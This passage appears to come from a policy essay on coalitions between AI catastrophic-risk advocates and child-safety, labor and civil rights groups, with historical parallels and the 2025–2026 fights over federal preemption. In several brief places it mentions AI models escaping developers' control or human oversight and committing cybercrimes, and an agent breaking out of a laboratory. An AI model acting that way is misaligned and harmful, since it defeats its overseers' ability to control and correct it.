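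Neither study covers the people who usually build political coalitions, such as union lobbyists, parents who campaign against chatbots and lawyers at consumer groups. These people may know each other well without having written a conference paper. *Whose Safety?* also found that most of the technical "safety" papers in such collections don't concern catastrophic risk.

Co-authors must also agree on methods and conclusions, which campaign partners need not do. Fonda and Towne could hardly have written a joint study of the tanneries in 1989, but they could share a platform. Two fields with few joint papers might therefore still have many political alliances. Counting co-authors could also overstate political ties, since a professor who works happily with colleagues from the other field cannot commit a union or a civil rights group to anything.

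Researchers' ties matter most when legislators want expert advice. A scientist whom both groups trust can tell each whether the other's claims are sound, which may prevent a quarrel like the one over the 2023 pause letter. But to find out whether brokers have shaped AI coalitions, someone would need to record who had worked together beforehand and compare the groups that joined with those that stayed out, as Corrigall-Brown and Meyer did for Win Without War.

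### Organizations that work on both concerns

A bridging organization, which works on both groups' concerns and links them, can keep contacts going when a broker changes jobs or burns out. Obach reports that the labor and environmental network that brought Fonda and Towne together developed from contacts made in response to two health threats. In 1978 toxic waste at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, forced more than 200 families from their homes. Local unions supported the homeowners, some of whom were union members. A health scare at a workplace elsewhere in the state produced similar contacts.

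The people at Love Canal who were both residents and union members already understood both sides' concerns. A few people in AI politics are in a similar position. A teacher, for example, may worry about chatbots that harm pupils, software that replaces staff and systems that nobody can control. Obach found that citizens' groups and workplace health advocates often acted as brokers, since the same poison can harm workers inside a plant and families outside it. People who investigate AI accidents might also act as brokers, because one failure can hurt users now and show how a worse one could happen.

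Encode AI began by campaigning for algorithmic justice, a present-harm cause, and later backed California bills on frontier models. This history may make it more credible to civil rights groups than an organization that took up their concerns only when it needed their support.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a recently founded professional body, brings researchers together under a mission that covers safety, ethics and the alignment of AI with human values. The proceedings of its second conference, in 2026, include *Mind the Gap!*. Roytburg and Miller praise the association but say its calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give parallel tracks that never meet as an example of compartmentalized coexistence. Roytburg and Miller would like joint tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and workshops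 that require technical and social scientists to write together. Such rules would create co-authors who might later act as brokers, but researchers who dislike the other field could submit elsewhere.

Bridging organizations also face what Obach calls the "coalition contradiction." A group has to look different from others to attract members and donors, but the more distinctive it is, the fewer issues it shares with possible partners. The problem is worse for groups with voluntary supporters than for unions, whose members belong through their workplace. If Encode AI covers both concerns, donors who care only about extinction or only about discrimination may prefer a specialist group. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has its own executives, the kind of paid staff that Wisconsin's network lost, but it will keep them only as long as someone is willing to fund work that no single member can claim as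 its own.

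## Policies that help both groups and policies that help only one

Contacts and paid staff can bring two groups into a campaign, but each group will still compare staying with other offers, so much depends on the policy. Groups with different fears can work together if one measure serves both. For example, if a law required AI companies to report serious incidents, parents' groups could learn how chatbots harm children, and catastrophic-risk groups could learn how models escape their developers' control.

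Opponents of such a law can try to divide its supporters by offering one group a policy that addresses only that group's concerns. For example, a ban on romantic chatbots for children would not stop a company from losing control of its models, and testing whether models can help people build biological weapons would not help someone whom hiring software had wrongly rejected.

### How a separate offer divides a coalition

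In this example with made-up numbers, a child-safety group and a catastrophic-risk group both back a broad AI bill worth 10 to each of them. If they campaign together, they win with probability 0.5, but working together lowers each group's payoff by 1. A group that campaigns alone wins with probability 0.2 and avoids that loss. An opponent then offers the child-safety group a narrow law that is certain to pass, worth 5 to that group and nothing to its partner.

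| Child-safety group's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign with its partner | 0.5 × 10 − 1 | 4 |
| Campaign alone | 0.2 × 10 | 2 |
| Accept the narrow law | 5 | 5 |
| Accept the narrow law and lose existing protections worth 3 | 5 − 3 | 2 |

The child-safety group leaves the coalition because accepting the narrow law is its best option. Its partner must then campaign alone, with an expected payoff of 2 instead of 4. But if accepting the law also removes existing protections worth 3 to the child-safety group, the offer is worth only 2 to the group, and it stays. An opponent who demands too much in return can therefore unintentionally keep a coalition together. So the state laws that Congress would override matter as much as the new protections in the 2026 offers.

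The less likely a coalition looks to win, the less opponents have to offer to divide it. If the coalition's chance of winning rose above 0.6, staying would be worth more than 5 and the same offer would fail.

The catastrophic-risk group could also make a counteroffer. If the child-safety group leaves, it gains 1 and its partner loses 2, so both would be better off if the catastrophic-risk group gave it something worth between 1 and 2 to stay. The offer need not be money. The catastrophic-risk group might lend its lobbyists to a separate bill on children.

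Distrust makes a coalition easier to break, and a rumor of secret talks could do almost as much damage as actual talks. Suppose that each group must spend 1 in advance and thinks there is a 50% chance the other will desert. A deserted group can expect only 1, the value of campaigning alone minus what it has already spent. Staying is then worth 2.5, the average of 4 if the partner stays and 1 if it deserts, so a narrow law worth 3 would be enough for the child-safety group to leave. It would have refused that offer if it had been sure its partner would stay.

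Groups that expect to need each other again have more to lose by leaving a coalition. The child-safety group gains 1 by taking the deal, but it loses 2, the difference between campaigning together and alone, if its old partner refuses to join its next campaign. The group therefore benefits from leaving only if the chance of another such campaign is below 50%. Unions and consumer groups lobby every year, so they have good reason to protect their reputations. An organization that expects a catastrophe within a few years may care less about whether other groups will work with it in ten years.

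Public pledges discourage groups from deserting a coalition. If a group has publicly promised to reject any law that overrides state protections, its members and future allies may punish it for accepting one. In the illustration, a penalty greater than 1 is enough to keep the group in the coalition. The pledge has to be specific, because nobody can tell when a group has broken a promise to support "human control". A pledge may also force the group to refuse a law that its members badly want.

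A group can accept a narrow law without betraying anyone. Parents might reasonably prefer guaranteed protection for their children now to an even chance of a broader bill. Groups also don't know their odds, and a narrow law can change them. It may set a precedent that makes the next law easier to pass, or it may end the public anger that made any law possible. Campaigners against nuclear testing hoped a limited agreement would lead to broader ones, but it mostly ended the public anger.

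### Fallout, disarmament and the treaty of 1963

Nuclear tests in the 1950s did immediate harm and helped governments develop weapons that could kill millions. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how an American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was turning up in wheat and milk. The body stores strontium in bones and teeth, much as it does calcium.

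The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) combined the two concerns from the start. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had called for world government after the bombing of Hiroshima, wrote its first newspaper advertisement in November 1957, and forty-eight prominent Americans signed it. In *Looking Back*, the historian Wittner quotes the advertisement's argument that an end to testing would stop the contamination and provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control".

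Many of SANE's supporters had a more immediate worry about cancer-causing radiation from the tests. EBSCO, a reference publisher, attributes the group's rapid early growth to this widespread concern. SANE grew to about 25,000 members, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. One of its best-known advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous baby doctor, looking anxiously at a little girl. Parents could support a test ban for their children's sake without having a view on how many missiles the United States should own.

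Scientists and volunteers in St. Louis measured the harm by testing baby teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information asked families to donate the teeth, and its volunteers organized "Tooth Roundups" in schools. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the US Public Health Service paid for a laboratory at Washington University that could detect strontium-90 in crushed teeth, and the laboratory began work in 1961. The committee eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950.

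That famous figure can't have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not start to lose their baby teeth until about 1969. The survey results that the physician Eric Reiss presented to the Senate in 1963 must have come from older children. Teeth also show how much strontium a child absorbed, but not whether it made the child ill. The survey probably had political value partly because collecting the teeth gave thousands of families a personal connection to a distant explosion.

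The campaign had influence, though nobody can say exactly how much. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun the year before. The Soviet Union broke it in 1961, and the other two soon resumed testing. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later credited SANE, the chemist Linus Pauling and Women Strike for Peace with persuading Kennedy to back the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. But the History News Network notes that Kennedy was already seeking a treaty when Wiesner received the tooth data. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both governments a strong reason to reduce tension.

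Cousins himself carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The talks had stalled over how many inspections each country would allow on its territory. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three a year, believing this would satisfy the Americans, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours persuading Khrushchev that it had been an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a major speech on peace, which Kennedy delivered in June.

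The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, since those were the hardest to detect from abroad and the main reason for wanting inspections. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, and the Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. It was in effect a separable policy, because it dealt with most of the fallout but let both countries keep developing their weapons. Nothing in Wittner's account suggests that Kennedy or Khrushchev intended to split the movement. A narrow deal can separate two concerns simply because it is the only deal negotiators can agree on.

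SANE did not treat the treaty as a betrayal either, and Cousins ran the public campaign to ratify it. Many newspapers welcomed the agreement as the start of a process that would end the nuclear threat. Supporting the treaty was defensible, since a comprehensive ban was unlikely in 1963 and atmospheric tests were contaminating children's food.

### What happened to testing and to the movement

The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty than in the five years before, and some of the later explosions were 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison overstates the increase, because the earlier period includes a moratorium of nearly three years. Still, the treaty failed to slow weapons development. Boyer quotes the arms-control specialist Bernard Feld, who in 1975 called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control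 disaster". Most countries did not agree to ban underground tests until 1996, and the US Senate rejected the 1996 treaty three years later.

Public interest in nuclear war collapsed. In 1959, 64% of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 came to its convention in the spring of 1964. SANE survived but turned to other work. At a board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons together made up item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam. In 1969 SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

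Boyer gives several reasons for the movement's decline, which suggests that the treaty's removal of the present harm was not the only cause. The treaty and improved relations with the Soviet Union made war seem less likely, and once tests moved underground, the danger became invisible. Publicity about nuclear power improved the atom's image. Strategists argued that large arsenals kept the peace by making any attack suicidal. The Vietnam War then drew away activists and reporters.

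The Vietnam War can't explain the start of the decline, because Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was already writing about the public's loss of interest in January 1964, more than a year before the war's major escalation. Some students, though, had switched to protesting against the war by the fall of 1963. The war probably does explain why the movement didn't recover in the late 1960s. The effects of the treaty and the thaw in the Cold War are much harder to tell apart, because the two came together.

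SANE had also damaged itself before the treaty. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd claimed that communists had infiltrated it. SANE responded by barring communists and expelling its Greater New York committee. Pauling and other directors then resigned, and the student branch broke away. But protest against testing kept growing outside SANE. In 1961, Women Strike for Peace drew 50,000 women to protests in 60 cities. The quarrel weakened the main organization, but it doesn't explain why the whole movement faded after 1963.

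In the test-ban campaign, SANE worked on both fallout and the risk of war, and many of its supporters must have feared both. The campaign was therefore not a coalition between two groups with separate worries, as in the illustration. The treaty separated the two concerns within one organization and even within individual people. It left disarmament activists with no visible daily harm to point to, and mass protest against nuclear weapons did not return until the 1980s.

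Catastrophic-risk groups that recruit parents worried about chatbots could end up in a position similar to SANE's. If companies made chatbots much safer for children, many of those parents might stop following AI policy. That would be no reason to oppose safer chatbots, just as SANE had no good reason to oppose the treaty. But groups that depend on public concern about children could use it to win laws and institutions that would last after the concern fades.

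Fallout and more advanced warheads both came from visible nuclear test explosions, so a complete ban on testing would have served both concerns. AI's harms, by contrast, have several sources. Biased hiring software, a chatbot that manipulates a teenager and an agent that breaks out of a laboratory may involve different models, companies and decisions, so few single measures would deal with all three. Harm from AI is also often harder to measure than fallout, which laboratories could detect as strontium in teeth. A rejected job applicant may never know that software was responsible.

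### Why environmental justice groups fought carbon trading

California's Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006 required the state to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. Part of the plan was carbon trading, known as cap-and-trade. The state limits total emissions by issuing a fixed number of allowances, each covering one metric ton, and lowers the number over time. A company must hand in enough allowances to cover what it emits. It can cut its emissions or buy allowances from companies that can cut theirs more cheaply. It could also meet up to 8% of its obligation with offsets, which are credits for reductions elsewhere, such as in a forest in another state.

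A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. The location matters a great deal to people who live near a refinery, though, because the fuel that produces the carbon dioxide also releases soot, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants that cause heart and lung disease. Under carbon trading, a refinery that buys allowances can go on polluting its neighborhood while the state meets its climate target. Carbon trading is therefore a separable policy, since it can satisfy people whose main concern is the climate while leaving local air as dirty as before.

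Environmental justice groups campaign against pollution that falls mainly on poor communities and people of color. They had good reason to expect those communities to lose out under carbon trading. Cushing, Blaustein-Rejto and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon trading, co-pollutants, and environmental equity*, found that California classed 38% of neighborhoods within 2.5 miles of a regulated plant as disadvantaged, compared with 19% of those farther away. Local pollution was the groups' main objection, but Boyce, Ash and Ranalli (2023), in *Environmental Justice and Carbon Pricing*, report that critics also argued that carbon pricing does little to reduce emissions, raises fuel costs for poor households and treats nature as something to buy and sell.

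In June 2009 the Association of Irritated Residents and other plaintiffs sued the California Air Resources Board, which had written the plan. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *Association of Irritated Residents v. California Air Resources Board* (2012), they argued that the plan didn't achieve the largest feasible reductions, failed to protect communities that already had too much pollution, and did nothing to prevent increases in local pollutants. They wanted direct limits on industry and agriculture. They were therefore asking for a stronger climate policy as well as cleaner air.

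A trial court ruled in March 2011 that the plan complied with the 2006 act but that the Board had not properly considered alternatives such as a carbon tax. It ordered the Board to stop carrying out the plan until it had done so. A follow-up order confined the dispute to carbon trading and let the rest of the program continue, according to *Court Orders Majority of California's Climate Law to Proceed* from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group.

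The victory was brief because the appeals court suspended the trial court's order. The Board added the missing analysis and adopted the plan again in August 2011. In June 2012 the California Court of Appeal upheld it, reasoning that the legislature had left nearly all such decisions to the Board. Trading began in 2013.

In the earlier illustration, the abandoned partner simply campaigned alone, but it can also attack the narrow law, as happened in the lawsuit. If its opposition left a narrow law worth 5 with only a 70% chance of surviving, the offer would be worth 3.5, less than the 4 from staying in the coalition. In California this threat was weak in the courts, because they gave the Board so much discretion. It was stronger in the legislature, where opposition, partly over local pollution, nearly prevented the program's renewal in 2017.

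### Whether trading widened pollution gaps

Cushing and colleagues compared emissions in 2011 and 2012 with those in the first three years of trading and found that 52% of regulated plants had increased their greenhouse gas emissions within the state. In neighborhoods where both greenhouse gases and fine particles from nearby plants rose, the median share of people of color was 85%, compared with 68% where greenhouse gases fell. The California Environmental Justice Alliance nicknamed the research the "I Told You So Report", according to Grist's *How California can make its cap and trade program more equitable*.

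These results don't show that trading caused the increases. The study had no comparison group of unregulated plants, and the increases happened partly because California was replacing coal power from other states with power from its own gas plants. This was good for the climate but bad for people who lived near the gas plants.

Several of the same researchers later studied 2016 and 2017 in *Up in the Air* (Pastor, Ash and colleagues, 2022). They found that pollution from regulated plants had by then fallen for disadvantaged communities in nearly all comparisons, but by less than elsewhere. The differences between neighborhoods were fairly small. People of color made up 68% of the population around the third of plants with the worst change in nitrogen oxides, and 63% around the third with the best.

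Hernandez-Cortes and Meng (2020), in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They compared regulated plants with unregulated ones to isolate the effect of trading, then used a model of how air carries pollution to estimate who breathed it. In the 2022 revision, they estimate that trading narrowed the exposure gap between disadvantaged and other communities by 7% a year for fine particles, 6% for larger particles and 10% for nitrogen oxides between 2012 and 2017. The gaps had been growing before trading began, and by 2017 they were back to roughly their 2008 levels.

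These figures cover only a small part of the problem. To isolate the effect of trading, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out plants that California's other climate rules also regulated, and their main sample accounted for just 5% of the state's reported greenhouse gas emissions. Boyce and colleagues object that this removed refineries and power plants, which produced three-quarters of the emissions under the program and worried environmental justice groups most. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng found similar results with a broader sample, but they acknowledge that in those estimates it is difficult to separate the effect of trading from that of the other rules.

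Pastor and colleagues criticize the main estimate for applying one average percentage reduction to every plant. If one neighborhood's plant emits 100 units and another's emits 50, a 10% cut at both automatically shrinks the gap from 50 to 45. The method therefore assumes that plants in poor neighborhoods won't buy allowances while others cut pollution. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng respond that allowing the reduction to vary with a plant's average emissions makes little difference. This only partly answers the criticism, because two plants with the same average emissions could still behave differently.

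The researchers also asked different questions. Pastor and colleagues studied how pollution changed near regulated plants, whatever the cause, while Hernandez-Cortes and Meng studied the effect of trading. Pollution could fall more slowly in poor neighborhoods for reasons unrelated to trading, even if trading helped those neighborhoods somewhat.

Other research is mostly more encouraging than the first study. *Benefits and Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Limits on Disadvantaged Communities*, from California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment, summarizes the agency's 2022 finding that disadvantaged communities and communities of color had benefited most from lower emissions, though a wide gap remained. *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program*, a study of toxic air pollutants, found a relative reduction in minority communities. Resources for the Future's *How Would Facility-Specific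 Emissions Caps Affect the California Carbon Market?* found that power plants and petroleum producers in disadvantaged communities cut greenhouse gases more slowly than similar plants elsewhere. Across all industries, however, sulfur and nitrogen oxides fell fastest at plants in those communities, partly because of other regulations.

The evidence does not support a general claim that trading widened pollution gaps. The increases in the first three years mostly did not last, but researchers still disagree about whether disadvantaged neighborhoods have since improved more than others. However, the environmental justice groups were right that the program allowed pollution to get worse in some places. At the Tesoro refinery in Carson, near Los Angeles, greenhouse gas emissions rose 41% and nitrogen oxide emissions rose 139% over the first five years of trading. Nearly 600,000 people live within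 five miles of the refinery, and 88% of them are people of color. Boyce and colleagues chose this refinery and four other plants because emissions there had risen, so the five are not typical.

### Adding the missing protection

California's legislature gradually attached local benefits to its climate policy. It required the state to spend a quarter of its cap-and-trade revenue on projects in or benefiting disadvantaged communities. In 2016 it paired a stricter climate target with a law directing the Air Resources Board to ensure that emissions fall in those communities, as the California Environmental Justice Alliance's *New Report Highlights Equity Flaws in California's Cap-and-Trade Program* describes. In 2026, the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) calculated that 77% of the fine-particle reduction from projects funded by cap-and-trade auctions benefited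 "priority populations".

These changes did not end the dispute. Environmental justice advocates still called carbon markets poor climate policy in 2022, according to Inside Climate News' *Why Do Environmental Justice Advocates Oppose Carbon Markets?*. Money for projects doesn't stop a nearby refinery from buying more allowances. In April 2026, the Board proposed to ease costs for refiners after complaints about gas prices (von Kaenel 2026, *California weakens cap-and-invest plan amid refinery backlash*). A promise of cleaner air is weaker when it depends on later decisions by regulators than when it is written into the original law.

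Boyce and colleagues propose writing the promise into law. Regulators would identify vulnerable communities, monitor their air and make sure that local pollutants there fell by at least 8% a year, the same rate as carbon emissions under the national cap they recommend. The guarantee would require no further cuts if supporters of carbon pricing are right that local air will improve anyway, and it would protect these communities if they are wrong. Boyce and colleagues also cite a simulation in which adding clean-air and justice goals to a 20% cut in the US power sector's carbon emissions raised costs by no more than 5% and produced health benefits worth more than twice the extra cost.

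AI advocates could use the same approach. A catastrophic-risk group that thinks its bill will also help workers or children could write that benefit into the bill as a requirement, with a way to check it, so that its partners would not have to take the group's word for it. This would also make it harder for legislators to pass one part of the bill without the other, although they could still remove the requirement by amendment.

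The approach suits some alliances better than others. California's regulators were already monitoring the plants, and Cushing and colleagues found that when a plant's greenhouse gas emissions changed by 1%, its fine particle emissions tended to change by about 0.66% in the same direction. Hiring discrimination and loss of control of AI may have no comparable link. A small company may sell biased hiring software that runs on a simple model, far below the threshold of any law on frontier models. A bill that covered both problems would have to regulate two sets of companies and would probably face opposition from both.

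Some of the most popular chatbots that harm children come from companies that also build frontier models. To address both harm to children and catastrophic risk, one law could require these companies to test their models, report accidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Catastrophic-risk groups should therefore find it easier to write a joint bill with child-safety groups than with civil rights groups whose main concern is hiring software.

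## Federal attempts to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

Both groups of AI advocates have the same reason to oppose federal preemption: one clause in a federal law can void state rules on hiring software, children's chatbots, deepfakes and frontier models. Since 2025, the White House and members of both parties in Congress have repeatedly proposed such clauses. Several of the proposals included concessions that could have split the opposition.

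### Why rivals unite under threat

Groups that want money from the same people usually have good reasons not to work together. In *Framing Faith*, Rohlinger and Quadagno (2009) summarize a common view among sociologists that such groups cooperate only in exceptional circumstances, when they need each other to avoid a political loss.

Staggenborg (1986), in *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, studied American organizations that supported legal abortion. In 1976, Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor people, paid for nearly a third of legal abortions, and the House of Representatives voted 207 to 167 to ban that funding. Threats like this brought the organizations together. According to Van Dyke and Amos, they also cooperated to take advantage of opportunities, such as when states cut back their anti-abortion laws.

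Staggenborg's explanation is largely about money: donors give more when a victory or a defeat seems close, so the organizations compete less.

The same reasoning predicts that the two groups of advocates will part when the urgency passes. Meyer (2003), in *Social Movements and Public Policy*, points out that every advocacy group has to appeal to both officials and donors. Officials are more likely to listen when groups agree on goals and tactics, but a group that wants donations has to look different from similar groups. While public attention is growing, groups lean toward cooperation, and some take up an issue outside their usual work, as churches and community associations did with nuclear weapons during the freeze campaign of the 1980s. When attention fades, groups go back to stressing their differences or drop the issue.

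McCammon and Van Dyke's comparison of studies found that coalitions needed either compatible ideologies or a threat to their members' goals, but even a threat did not unite groups whose beliefs were far apart. Preemption should therefore unite catastrophic-risk groups with consumer and child-safety groups fairly easily, but do much less to win over researchers who think talk of extinction is itself harmful.

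### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected, and more than 100 organizations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, had objected in a joint letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy group that works on both present harms and catastrophic risk, also opposed the moratorium.

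Later offers resembled an early deal negotiated in the Senate by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor. Their five-year moratorium would have spared some state laws on children's safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Critics said the exceptions were too weak, and Blackburn dropped the deal. She argued that Congress should pass its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, before it stopped states from acting. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

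The margin makes the opposition look larger than it was, because Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost, and other senators who liked the idea presumably did the same. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating preemption language again in November, this time hoping to add it to the annual defense bill. Congressional leaders left it out.

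President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that set up the task force to sue states over their AI laws. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The order criticized a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. It also told Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety. Civil rights groups therefore had much more to fear from the order than child-safety groups did.

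Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State*, 2026). If EPIC is right, the serious threat to those laws comes from Congress.

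### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the bargain.

The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy the models. A document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws that states could no longer enforce: a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, part of another California law on marking AI-generated content, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document called the change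 to the frontier safety laws "federalizing" them, though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans to manage catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to explain how they would handle a model that got around human oversight. Violations could cost $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules. The largest laboratories would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

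Catastrophic-risk groups had the most to gain or lose from this draft, because the state laws it would have replaced were mostly the ones they cared about. On a plain reading, the draft could have left state limits on hiring software in place. Yet labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

One reason was that critics expected the clause to reach further than its wording suggested, because the line between developing a model and deploying it is hard to draw. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm in conversations with children, for example, a company might be able to comply only by training its model differently. It could then argue in court that the state was regulating development.

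ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state AI laws into a ceiling. ARI had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also opposed it, saying states had already done far more than the draft would to protect children and consumers.

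Steinhauser's statement is some of the better evidence of loyalty between the two groups. He leads a catastrophic-risk organization, yet he objected to a draft in which Congress offered rules on catastrophic risk, partly to defend other people's laws. But he also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, so he was not turning down a deal he would otherwise have wanted. His case is therefore only a weak example of the fourth level of cooperation, at which a group gives up something valuable for a partner's sake.

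It is also unclear whether the opponents of June 2026 formed a coalition, since groups that object to the same clause for different reasons can defeat it without coordinating. ARI bought its own advertisements, Steinhauser issued his own statement, and the reports describe unions and consumer advocates as opponents but mention no joint campaign.

### Trading state AI laws for child safety

Six days after the draft appeared, news broke that the White House was negotiating a different bargain with senators. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026), citing Axios, reported that the deal would block state AI regulation for three years in exchange for passing three online safety measures: the Kids Online Safety Act; the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness; and a federal requirement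 for age verification.

Blackburn was leading the work on the text. She had defeated the moratorium a year earlier, partly because Congress had not passed the Kids Online Safety Act, and the administration was now offering to pass it.

The package closely resembled the worked example of an offer that splits a coalition. Parents' groups had wanted the children's bill for years, and actors had an obvious interest in the likeness bill, but neither bill would address a frontier model that escaped its developer's control. For an opponent of state AI laws, the bills were well suited to winning over the child-safety campaigners and entertainment unions that had begun to work with catastrophic-risk groups.

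The three-year limit made the offer more attractive to some groups than to others. A child-safety group would lose its state AI laws for three years but could expect to keep the federal protections after the ban expired. For someone who expects AI to surpass humans within a few years, the ban could cover the whole period when state laws on frontier AI would matter.

A group that took the deal might also lose interest in the rest of the fight. Meyer describes how the draft turned the Vietnam War from a distant event into a personal danger for young men and their families, and swelled the antiwar movement. When the draft ended in 1972, the movement lost some of its most zealous recruits, though the winding down of American involvement in the war also contributed. Parents who won a federal law on children's safety might similarly leave the argument over state powers to others.

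Free speech groups refused the bargain. Some, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, already opposed age checks. The bargain therefore divided present-harm advocates from each other as well as from catastrophic-risk advocates. A group could object to the federal measures, the loss of state laws, or both.

The response of child-safety groups is harder to establish. Two of them, Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, signed a letter in September that asked the Senate to let states go beyond any federal rules. Design It For Us signed even though it wants websites to check users' ages, which was part of the White House's offer. The letter concerned a different bill, though, so the signatures do not prove that either group would have rejected the June package if Congress had been about to pass it. Fairplay and the Heat Initiative did not sign, but that does not show whether they would have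 accepted the trade.

### The Senate talks of September 2026

By September, bipartisan Senate talks were the most likely route to a federal AI law. The negotiators wanted to require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a legal "duty of care") and to let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

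For catastrophic-risk groups, this was a much better offer than the one in June. A federal power to stop a dangerous model before release was close to what many of them had long wanted, and no state could use such a power as effectively. They were more likely to give up their partners' state laws for this proposal than for any other.

The negotiators, however, had not settled how far to go. On September 9, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made her concerns public (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). That same week, more than two dozen organizations from the left and right urged the White House to publish its voluntary framework for AI security (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

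### Who signed the letter of September 16

On September 16, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with their conditions for a federal law. ARI (2026) published the letter. The organizations fall roughly into these types:

| Type | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Mainly catastrophic risk | Alliance for Secure AI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
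| AI policy, both concerns | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI |
| Consumers and technology policy | Consumer Reports, Demand Progress Action, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Children and families | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies |
| Democratic reform | Common Cause, Issue One |
| Other | CommonDefense.us, Economic Security Project Action, Humans in Control |

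Only about a quarter of the organizations work mainly on catastrophic risk, but their concerns shaped the text. The signers said that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They cited whistleblower accounts, models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes, and that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents.

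Prominent AI ethics researchers attacked this kind of language as hype in 2023, but Consumer Reports and Common Cause endorsed it three years later. Signers of the March 2026 declaration could support its broad principles without sharing the safety movement's worst fears, whereas signing this statement meant endorsing those fears. The summer's incidents probably made this easier, though some may have signed mainly for the demands that followed.

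The signers made three demands:

- Congress should empower the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, instead of leaving companies to set their own.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models and the way companies develop them.
- Federal rules should be a floor, and states should keep the right to go further.

The signers called these demands the minimum they would expect. They gave child safety half a sentence near the end, listing "additional child chatbot safety requirements" and whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention. They did not mention discrimination, jobs or deepfakes.

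The third demand was worth a lot to the present-harm groups. If states keep the right to go beyond federal law, every state law on children, consumers or hiring has a better chance of surviving, whatever the frontier rules turn out to be. The two groups could agree on this without ranking their worries. The bargain looks worse for the present-harm groups at first, and a little like that of the Ogoni, who campaigned on their allies' issues to win support. Some of the imbalance is there because the letter addressed a bill about advanced AI that the Senate was negotiating.

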